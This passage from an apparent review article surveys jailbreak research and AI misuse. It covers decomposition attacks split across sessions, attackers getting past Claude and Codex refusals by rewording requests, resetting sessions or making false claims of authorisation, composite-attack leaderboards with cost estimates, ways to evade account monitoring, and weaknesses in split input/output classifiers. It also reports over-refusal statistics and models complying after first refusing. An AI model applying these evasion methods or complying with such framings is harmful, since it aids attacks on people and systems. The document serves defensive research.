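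### When context is real evidence

Context is legitimate evidence about a person's purpose, so a defence cannot simply ignore such material. Pharmacologists discuss controlled substances, and security staff analyse malicious software. A model that ignored their documents would have to refuse many of their requests or answer the same requests from everyone. But an attacker can attach a genuine paper as easily as a professional can, and the model usually cannot check who the user is.

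Honest explanations do not necessarily make models more likely to help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending computer systems in an official competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and watered-down answers as refusals. The rate was 21.8% when students said that they had authorisation or described their defensive role, and 11.6% when they did not.

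Students may have mentioned authorisation more often when their requests sounded dangerous, so the researchers removed these statements and kept the tasks the same. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They appear to have reworded only requests that the models had refused, so random variation could explain part of the fall. These models are old now, but the result contrasts awkwardly with that of Hung and colleagues. A plain statement of purpose, which a real professional is likely to give, may make a refusal more likely, while borrowed expertise may make one less likely.

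Retrieved documents can also make models refuse harmless questions (over-refusal). Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave models such questions with three, five or seven documents, usually including some harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the questions, and Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Refusals increased with the number of harmful documents. Adjusting the models' internal activations reduced the rates to 4.3% and zero, respectively, but the researchers chose the settings using part of the test set, so the method might work less well on other data.

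Added safeguards have similar drawbacks. Hung and colleagues tried a separate model that flagged suspicious requests and gave the main model guidance on how to respond. This reduced their attack's success rate on Qwen3 8B from 100% to 61%, but made Llama 3 8B refuse every request, harmful or not. Fine-tuning on safe conversations avoided that problem and reduced the success rate from 100% to 66% on Qwen3 8B and from 83% to 74% on Llama 3 8B. Most scores on tests of general ability changed little, but these tests also don't measure over-refusal.

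In the first experiment, the safety classifiers protecting GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 models blocked some of the published papers before the model could answer. When Nawal and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to screen answers based on web pages, it caught most of the harmful ones but had a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports a more recent but anecdotal case in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis that Claude Opus 5 and several open models answered.

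Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose giving a request's stated purpose much less weight. In their example, three leading models refused a request with one introduction but carried out the same actions with another. Their framework weighs how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do and how much expertise it requires against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. An impressive document would then not make a dangerous answer acceptable, and professionals could get help with routine work without proving a good purpose. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that the framework judges one request at a time, so an attacker could still divide a harmful task into requests that each contribute very little.

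## Tasks divided among separate sessions: documented misuse

Judging one request at a time, as Linder and colleagues propose, works worst when the attacker sends each request in a separate session. If an attacker spreads a harmful request over a long conversation or document, the model still receives all the parts in one input and could in principle put them together. With separate sessions, the model never receives the parts together. A person or program outside the model divides the task, collects the answers and joins them.

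### What one conversation cannot reveal

If an attacker's conversation is identical to a legitimate user's, a model is equally likely to refuse either one. Developers can make refusal more likely and turn away more legitimate users, or make it less likely and help more attackers, but no training method can make the model refuse the attacker more often than the legitimate user. A better model may notice fainter clues, but a refusal rule that considers only one conversation can't use information missing from that conversation.

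This limit follows from logic, but how often attackers reach it has to be measured, because most parts of a harmful task contain some clue to its purpose.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

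The group built a system that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. Software outside the model kept track of progress and combined the results from different sessions. The attackers also falsely claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences.

The two methods probably reinforced each other. The false purpose made each task plausible, and dividing the work hid evidence that would have contradicted that purpose. Anthropic does not say how often Claude refused, or how well either method would have worked alone.

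The campaign only partly fits the pattern of dividing tasks among separate sessions, because Claude helped to split up the attacks and kept track of the work across sessions over several days. It also sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which is hard to reconcile with a defensive test. Some sessions therefore probably contained enough information for Claude to refuse.

Anthropic says it detected the campaign because of the "sustained nature of the attack". At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second, a pattern not visible in any single request. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

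In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They gave the espionage group the maximum risk score of 100. The group stood out because it linked its attack techniques into a largely automatic operation. Counting techniques would not have singled it out, because it used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. Across the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (r = 0.27). The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so attackers who escaped detection may look different.

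### How later attackers dealt with refusals

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they do not show how common each method is. Only one case, which concerned the copying of a model's abilities, involved its Fable or Mythos models.

An Iranian actor was developing spying software for use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the actor broke the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions. Many of these tasks looked like ordinary web development. The actor also used 16 separate organisations registered with the service. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided work, so the size of the difference is unknown.

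In another case, a user linked to China's security services asked Claude to process a report on suppressing dissent. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. Anthropic does not explain what the user changed. It also describes at length how a Russian espionage group automated its operations, but does not say whether Claude refused any of the group's requests or, if so, how the group responded.

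Some operations divided the work among different companies' models. A Chinese studio used Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Another company's model suggested replies for paid workers, and an image model produced pictures. Anthropic says the deception was not visible from inside any exchange, because the instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play service. That seems too strong, since the instructions also told Claude never to disclose that the personas were automated, and in a few sampled exchanges Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued.

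Developers may also respond to refusals by sending the requests to another model. One platform gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Its developers added a mechanism that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them.

### Misuse with simple prompts

Other attackers needed much less preparation. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions recovered from a server that an attacker had taken over. The attacker breached at least 14 companies, mostly with Claude Code and occasionally with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that many prompts were vague and showed little skill, and that Claude worked out the details.

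The attacker presented the work as an authorised red-team exercise, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems. The logs contain only ten policy blocks, nine from Claude Opus 4.5 and one from GPT-5.2-Codex. The attacker got past most of them by rewording the request and insisting that the exercise was authorised. Most blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data, but the attacker eventually got a list of suggestions.

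The attacker's sessions included both a claim that the work was an authorised test and a plan to sell stolen data, which contradicts that claim, so missing information was not the main problem. The models were at least a generation old, which may have contributed. It is also unclear how much the claim helped the attacker, since the logs contain no comparison without it. Campbell and colleagues found that older models refused more often when students said they had authorisation.

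According to The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026), a later attacker got around refusals by resetting the session and making the same claim, that they were testing their own systems. A reset removes the earlier refusal from the model's input, and Li and colleagues found that a refusal in the history makes a model less likely to comply.

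Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a larger collection of prompt logs that attackers left behind by mistake. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports the study's finding that hackers of all skill levels easily got past safeguards. Studies of recovered logs probably overrepresent careless attackers, and Anthropic's selection of notable cases probably overrepresents elaborate attacks, so neither shows what is typical. Together, however, they show that serious misuse does not require an elaborate jailbreak.

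### How much division helps an attacker

None of these cases shows what dividing a task adds, because nobody ran the same operation undivided. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured this in a controlled test, building on attacks that other researchers had proposed in 2024. Their attacker has a weak model without safeguards and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model divides a harmful question into innocent-looking parts, the strong model answers them, and the weak model uses the answers to solve the original question. The benefit to the attacker is

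misuse uplift = success rate of the attack − success rate of the weak model alone

To measure this, the researchers needed questions that the weak model could not answer and the strong model would refuse. GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 candidates based on an existing set of questions about hazardous subjects. The researchers kept the 4,042 whose answers several capable models agreed on, then used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet to test for refusal, which left 1,227. After they removed the questions that weaker models could answer, 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity remained.

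The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the biology questions for some of the models. The third column shows the best score among four other jailbreaks, including Crescendo, and the last shows the score for an improved version of the division attack. Each attack could call the strong model up to 12 times per question.

| Model | Direct question | Best other jailbreak | Divided question |
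|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |

Dividing the questions made the biggest difference on GPT-5, which resisted the other attacks best. It gave no advantage on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered many of the questions when asked directly. In a separate test with questions that models were willing to answer, dividing the questions reduced accuracy. The benefit therefore comes from avoiding refusals, not from using more computation on each question.

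The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the uplift on GPT-5, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The appropriate baseline is the weak model's score on its own, which was close to random guessing on these multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts, probably because many still contained signs of harm. The test is small and uses agreement between models instead of verified answers. Choosing the right option is also much easier than carrying out dangerous laboratory work.

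### Monitoring an account's history

A provider can recover some of the missing information by examining all of an account's activity. Brown and colleagues compared this with checking each prompt separately. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

For single prompts, Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on parts of divided questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

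The researchers then built a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and has a model judge them together. This raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard 3, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. A prompt history seems to help mainly when the model judging it is good at working out how the prompts fit together.

Attackers can respond by mixing in harmless prompts. A monitor that checks only the latest prompts then misses the earlier harmful ones. Keeping the most suspicious prompts reduces this problem, but Brown and colleagues found that the added harmless prompts could still greatly increase false positives.

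Even a low false-positive rate is a problem when attackers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 10,000 is an attacker and a monitor flags 90% of attackers and 1% of other users. Among a million users, it would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The provider could not safely ban every flagged account automatically, and staff reviewing the accounts would have to read thousands of innocent people's conversations.

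Monitoring also requires the provider to keep records. Some customers use services with zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their conversations. The virology platform used such a service to hide its content. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires some data retention, as well as information about users and their institutions.

The company's own investigations illustrate the drawbacks. It searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not claim that the scientists in its published biology cases intended harm, and it withheld their names because naming them could endanger them. The monitor that Brown and colleagues propose would store only a few prompts per user but would still have to score every prompt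 to choose them.

Verifying users in advance can also supply information that a conversation lacks. Guru and colleagues describe a programme that lets approved security professionals use Claude for work that could serve either attack or defence. The programme could reduce false alarms for people who qualify, but they have to identify themselves first.

Account monitoring works only if the provider can link an attacker's sessions. One producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. A political hacker ran a campaign for a month on stolen access keys, so the hacker's traffic was mixed with that of the keys' owners. In the case of the 14 companies, the attacker used a copy of a software developer's Claude installation, and OALABS Research found that the developer was using the same instance. A monitor could mistake the two for one person and block the victim. Anthropic can require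 identity checks when it suspects abuse, but the checks are less useful if the attacker has stolen access from someone who would pass them.

When an attacker uses several companies' models, no provider has the whole history. Companies can share what they find, as when a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political influence operation in Kenya. But sharing reduces users' privacy further by involving more organisations, and it doesn't reveal work done with an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer. In Brown and colleagues' test, the attacker uses such a local model to divide the question and join the answers.

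## Testing combinations at scale: the FAR.AI leaderboard

Most of the earlier attacks rely on one main idea, such as a false history or a scattered document. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested composite attacks, which combine several techniques, on the flagship models of four companies: Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) and Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI). Timm and colleagues limited the tests to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Companies have worked hardest on safeguards against hacking and biological weapons, so weaknesses there probably mean weaknesses elsewhere.

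### Building attacks from parts

The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the techniques instead of copying the prompts, because companies tend to block prompts that have circulated widely. Each technique has one of four functions:

- **Core strategies (23)** carry the harmful request, for example inside a document that the model has to complete.
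- **Augmentations (21)** support the request without containing it. They include personas, false claims of authority and invented turns.
- **Transformations (17)** change the form of the text by encoding it, translating it or turning it into an image.
- **Follow-ups (6)** are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first response.

A technique acts on one or more layers of the model's input. Timm and colleagues count the system prompt, message history, tools (both their definitions and their results), user prompt and follow-up turns as layers. These layers are mostly the same as context sources, although documents do not have a layer of their own.

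A complete attack, or variant, has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. If every technique were compatible with every other, the number of variants would be

23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6.1 billion

where 18 and 7 include the option of leaving out the transformation or the follow-up. Some combinations make no sense, and Timm and colleagues put the number of valid ones in the hundreds of millions.

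### One user message and several layers

Timm and colleagues also write that they delivered each variant as a single user message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups. This seems to contradict the list of layers, and they do not reconcile the two.

The researchers probably use "single user message" to mean the one new message in each call. They use the phrase to distinguish their tests from those in which a model works as an agent or an attacker adapts to its replies. They define the model input as everything sent to the model, and their techniques include personas in the system prompt and invented turns in the conversation history. Any tool results must also have been invented, since the models were not running as agents with real tools.

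The researchers may still have pasted everything into one user message. This might not have changed the results much, because Response Attack worked almost as well in that form. But Timm and colleagues do not break down success by layer, so their results show how well combinations of techniques work but not how much an attacker gains by spreading them over several sources.

In an earlier FAR.AI test, reported in *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused every plain request. An attack that used only the user prompt succeeded 100% of the time. One that also used the system prompt succeeded 99.6% of the time, as did one that used both prompts and a prefilled start to the response. The user-prompt attack took about 15 minutes to prepare because it reused a jailbreak that someone had posted online for an older DeepSeek model. The other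 two took 45 and 150 minutes. The user prompt alone was enough against this model, so the test could not show whether additional sources increase the success rate.

### Screening 1,500 variants

Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly assembled variants and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together by hand. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about equally.

They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains (radiological and nuclear weapons count as one). Half ask for technical information that is dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and the other half are more general but openly malicious. The researchers made each request ten times and counted it as a success if any response complied. Without a jailbreak, Claude Fable 5 complied with none of the requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Grok 4.5 with 15.

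A universal jailbreak in this study is a variant that succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, or 54 of the 72. Trying every variant on every request and all four models would have taken 2.16 million prompts, so the researchers screened the variants in three stages:

1. They tried each variant on eight requests per domain and kept it for that model and domain if it succeeded on at least four.
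2. They tested the remaining variants on 24 new requests per domain and again required success on half.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests and applied the 75% threshold.

The first stage used 240,000 prompts. It would rarely have eliminated a good attack, since a variant with a 75% chance of success on each request would pass about 97% of the time.

### Random and expert search

The table shows how many variants were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain.

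| Model | Random variants (1,000) | Rate | Expert variants (500) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 6.3% | 385 | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.8% | 231 | 46.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The difference between Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro under random search is too large to be chance, with 95% confidence intervals of about 5.0% to 8.0% and 1.1% to 2.8%, respectively. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks.

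The raw counts understate how much the expert helped, because the expert set was half the size. In terms of rates, expert variants were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. To see why, the researchers calculated each technique's contribution in the random set:

marginal lift = success rate of variants with the technique − success rate of variants without it

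The expert relied on a small number of techniques that raised the success rate. Random variants often included techniques that made no difference or lowered it, so combining more techniques doesn't necessarily make an attack stronger. The researchers allowed only one transformation per variant because models often can't make sense of text that has gone through several.

The expert variants mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random ones, but more effectively. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the success rates of random and expert variants were closely correlated (ρ = 0.93). Expert jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains, while random ones tended to work in only one. The expert did not tailor the variants to any model or domain, so a specialised set might have done even better.

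Biology was the exception, as random search found no universal biology jailbreaks on any of the four models. Ten of the expert variants had been universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3, but none worked on Grok 4.5. Providers also blocked the most plain requests in biology, stopping over 80% for each model before it could respond. This suggests that separate filters helped, but it's only a correlation. Anthropic's service blocked every plain request in every domain, so the results for Claude Fable 5 provide little evidence of how well its refusal training would work alone.

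### What zero successes rules out

Finding no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants does not show that none exist. If a share p of all valid variants would pass the test, the chance of drawing n at random and finding none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three. With 1,000 variants, the result therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a true rate above about 0.3% for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

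That is well below the rates for the other two models, but the pool is very large. Even in a pool of only 100 million variants, 0.3% would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The limit also applies only to this pool, and an attacker with a technique outside the 67 might do better.

The rule does not apply to the 500 expert variants, because they were not a random sample. Their failure may still be the stronger evidence, since 77% of the same variants were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5.

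### What it costs to find a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in two ways. The simpler estimate divides their spending on random search by the number of jailbreaks found, which gives about $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These averages imply total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and many of those found were close variations on each other. The second estimate therefore assumes that the attacker tries variants one at a time, testing each on eight requests and confirming the promising ones on about 100. Roughly,

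cost = price per attempt × variants tried before one works × attempts per variant

with an adjustment for near-duplicates. By this estimate, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 for chemical weapons and $206 for cyberattacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is $307 to $581. These ranges leave out biology, where random search found nothing. Skipping the quick first test would raise the costs to between $719 and $954 for Grok 4.5 and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

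The choice of method can change which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for cyberattacks, Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by the average method. By the second method, cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four domains where random search succeeded. The post also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but the full results include no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

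For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is more than $14,200 in every domain. It is calculated by applying the rule of three to the cost formula, so it reflects the size of the test rather than a measured price. A lucky attacker could spend less.

The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so their ranking is more reliable than the dollar estimates. Those estimates cover only the provider's charges and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

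### How FAR.AI judged the responses

GPT-5.4 mini scored each response from 0 to 1 on three measures: how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of the harmful information on a checklist written for that request it included. A jailbreak counted as successful if the response scored at least 0.75 on each of the first two measures and at least 0.5 on the third.

To check these scores, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the responses and generally agreed (Cohen's κ = 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The automated judge matched the human labels 89.0% of the time. It counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones.

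These error rates are probably a little too low. Before calculating them, the researchers had people relabel the 84 responses where the judge and the first labeller disagreed, without seeing either verdict. This corrected some human mistakes and reduced the false-negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. But the researchers did not recheck the responses where both had agreed, so the review could only improve the judge's results.

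Since the judge misses many more successes than it invents, the 75% threshold is stricter than it looks. If t is a variant's true success rate, the measured rate is about

0.764 × t + 0.023 × (1 − t)

For this to reach 75%, t would have to be about 98%. The errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, but the number of universal jailbreaks is probably an underestimate.

The problem could be greatest in biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes. At that rate, an attack that always worked would score only about 67% and would not count as universal. Ten variants passed the threshold on Grok 4.3, so the judge cannot have missed a third of the successes for every attack. Still, its errors may make biology safeguards look stronger than they are.

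Missed successes are less likely to explain the results for Anthropic and OpenAI. The labelled sample included 200 randomly chosen responses from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none counted as a successful jailbreak after the review.

The labellers were not specialists in weapons or biology, and neither they nor the judge checked whether the harmful information was correct. Some jailbreaks make a model's answers less accurate, which would make an attack counted as successful less dangerous. However, Struppek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken.

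### The Minimal Standard and adaptive attacks

FAR.AI published the results with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires a company to have reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks works reliably in the tested domains. Timm and colleagues argue that the standard is achievable because some companies already meet it, and they credit layered defences, including safety classifiers, for the stronger results. A model that fails the standard lacks protection available elsewhere, but meeting the standard does not show that a model is secure.

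The main reason is that the tests exclude adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses the model's responses to improve the next attempt. Timm and colleagues left them out because searching separately against each model would have required too many resources at this scale, but they acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-protected models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies reported that every system tested had eventually failed, although better safeguards had increased the time needed for some models from ten minutes to seven hours over six months.

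FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models come out, but it does not appear to have published newer results by early December 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, covers more recent models and measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In tests of requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, the rates were 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people can adapt their attacks. In the one held in late November 2026, attacks succeeded against all 24 models, at rates from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt.

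These rates do not show whether Gemini has become safer since July, because FAR.AI measured how many attack designs work reliably, while Gray Swan averaged the success rate over attempts. A 5% success rate per attempt could come from one universal jailbreak among 20 attacks, or from 20 attacks that each work occasionally.

### Why success rates from different studies don't compare

Success rates also depend on the requests, the judge, the number of attempts and the threshold for success. For example, Fu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it received the judge's top score in a single attempt, while Lin and colleagues accepted a much lower score after repeated revisions.

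In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much these choices matter. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B with the same 50 requests, then scored the responses in three ways. The first counted a response as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase, and the second used a trained classifier. In the third, Qwen3 30B judged whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was. The table gives average success rates in per cent for three of the attacks.

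| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| DeepInception, which uses nested fiction | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks by the first two methods and the worst by the third. The researchers read 50 of the responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contained no refusal, but they were useless to an attacker. However, the Qwen3 judge counted as successful many DeepInception responses that the classifier rejected, so it was not always the strictest. Without human labels for individual responses, it isn't possible to say how often each method was wrong.

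Changing the number of attempts could also reverse which attack did better. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request initially did 32 percentage points better than DeepInception, but it could generate up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception had one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five responses, the rewriting attack did 50 points worse than DeepInception. They had also reduced the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the new response limit may not explain the whole change.

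Repeating a plain request can appear to work without a jailbreak. Llama 2 answered none of the 50 plain requests in the main test. When the researchers made each request 100 times unchanged, the Qwen3 judge counted at least one success for half of them, and the refusal-phrase method counted at least one for all 50. Some of those responses were incoherent or off-topic, and taking the best of 100 gives a judge many chances to make a mistake, but a single refusal is still weak evidence that a model will always refuse.

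The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. Including harmless requests prevents a model from getting the top score by refusing everything, but the combined index cannot be compared with an attack success rate. Artificial Analysis also tests commercial models through their companies' own services but tests open models without safety classifiers, so scores for the two groups are not directly comparable.

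*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity. The scale would consider what an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. It could help companies decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it would not make existing success rates comparable.

### The MLCommons benchmark

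Changes between versions of the same benchmark can be misleading too. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models on 264 requests covering 11 types of harm, from violent crime to defamation. They made each request plainly and then with different jailbreaks, and calculated

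resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

Every attack in the benchmark fits in one user prompt, so it does not test combinations of context sources. Across 11 attacks, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. In version 0.5, the gap was 19.8 points.

The two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the fall does not necessarily mean that models have become safer. In version 1.0, the three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old result. If all eight models count equally, the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero. Including more large models could therefore lower the overall gap even if no model had improved.

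Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain requests. According to MLCommons, none of the 39 systems in version 0.5 had done better under attack. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether the three models had recognised the jailbreaks and refused them, the models had failed to understand the altered requests, or the judge had failed to understand the models' answers.

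The rate of unsafe responses varied considerably with the type of attack. It was 35.7% for role-play and templates, and 32.8% for attacks that put the request in a structured format. Encoding, direct attempts to override the rules, and small changes to the text each had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. Supplying a context in which the request seems acceptable apparently worked better than disguising its wording, though some models may have been unable to read the encoded requests.

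The judge was also much less accurate than FAR.AI's in validation. It missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and classified 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. If it had misclassified safe responses at that rate across the whole benchmark, it would have classified at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe, even if all of them were safe. It classified only 18.65% as unsafe under attack, so the validation sample must have been harder to judge than the benchmark as a whole. The published error rates therefore cannot be used to correct the results. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise.

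Tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro led to different conclusions. In the MLCommons benchmark, the model was slightly safer under attack than without one. In FAR.AI's test five months earlier, all three attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time in every domain. MLCommons averaged over a fixed set of attacks, including weak ones that an attacker could ignore, while Struppek and colleagues reported three that worked.

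## Classifiers that read the whole exchange

Timm and colleagues credited layered defences, including safety classifiers, for some models' ability to withstand their tests. Anthropic, which makes one of those models, has published two generations of its classifiers. The newer design checks the input and the response together. The older one checked them separately, which left a gap that attackers could use.

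### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the older design. It is named for its "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone acquire restricted chemicals.

A language model without safety training generated requests and answers, some allowed by these rules and some prohibited. The researchers translated and reworded them, added known jailbreak techniques, and trained the classifiers on the results. If a new danger emerges, the company can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

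The system had two classifiers. One checked the whole input before the model answered. The other checked the response without access to the input, updating its estimate of harm after each token so that the system could stop a harmful answer partway through.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of them got the model to answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions. An improved version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

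Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an automated test of 10,000 jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which 86% succeeded without classifiers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, also from Anthropic, reports that the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%. Some of the prompts targeted the classifiers, but the set was fixed, so the test did not include attackers who learn from each failure.

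### The gap between the two checks

An attacker can split a request within the input so that each part looks harmless. The input classifier must then work out the combined meaning. Fu and colleagues found that models often fail to act on this meaning even when they understand it. An attacker can also get the model to answer in a form that makes sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier does not see.

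A single attack can defeat both the input and output classifiers because each receives only half of the exchange. If they failed independently and each missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both. Sharma and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem and trained the input classifier to block requests for answers that would be unintelligible on their own. This made the output classifier depend on the input classifier, so an attacker who got past the first could also weaken the second.

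In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the older design further and found that attackers could exploit both weaknesses. They replaced its two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges a response together with the input that produced it.

### How the exchange classifier works

The exchange classifier first checks the input alone, as the old input classifier did. Once the model begins to answer, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens together with the input and the response so far. If its estimate of harm crosses a threshold, the system stops the response. The system stores and reuses its earlier computations to avoid processing the whole input again for every batch.

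Checking repeatedly helps because a divided request often becomes easier to recognise once the model starts to respond. The model may put the parts together, and the result often resembles text that the classifier already blocks. The harm signal that Chua and colleagues measured also returned at this stage. It usually did not stop the model, but a classifier can cut the response off.

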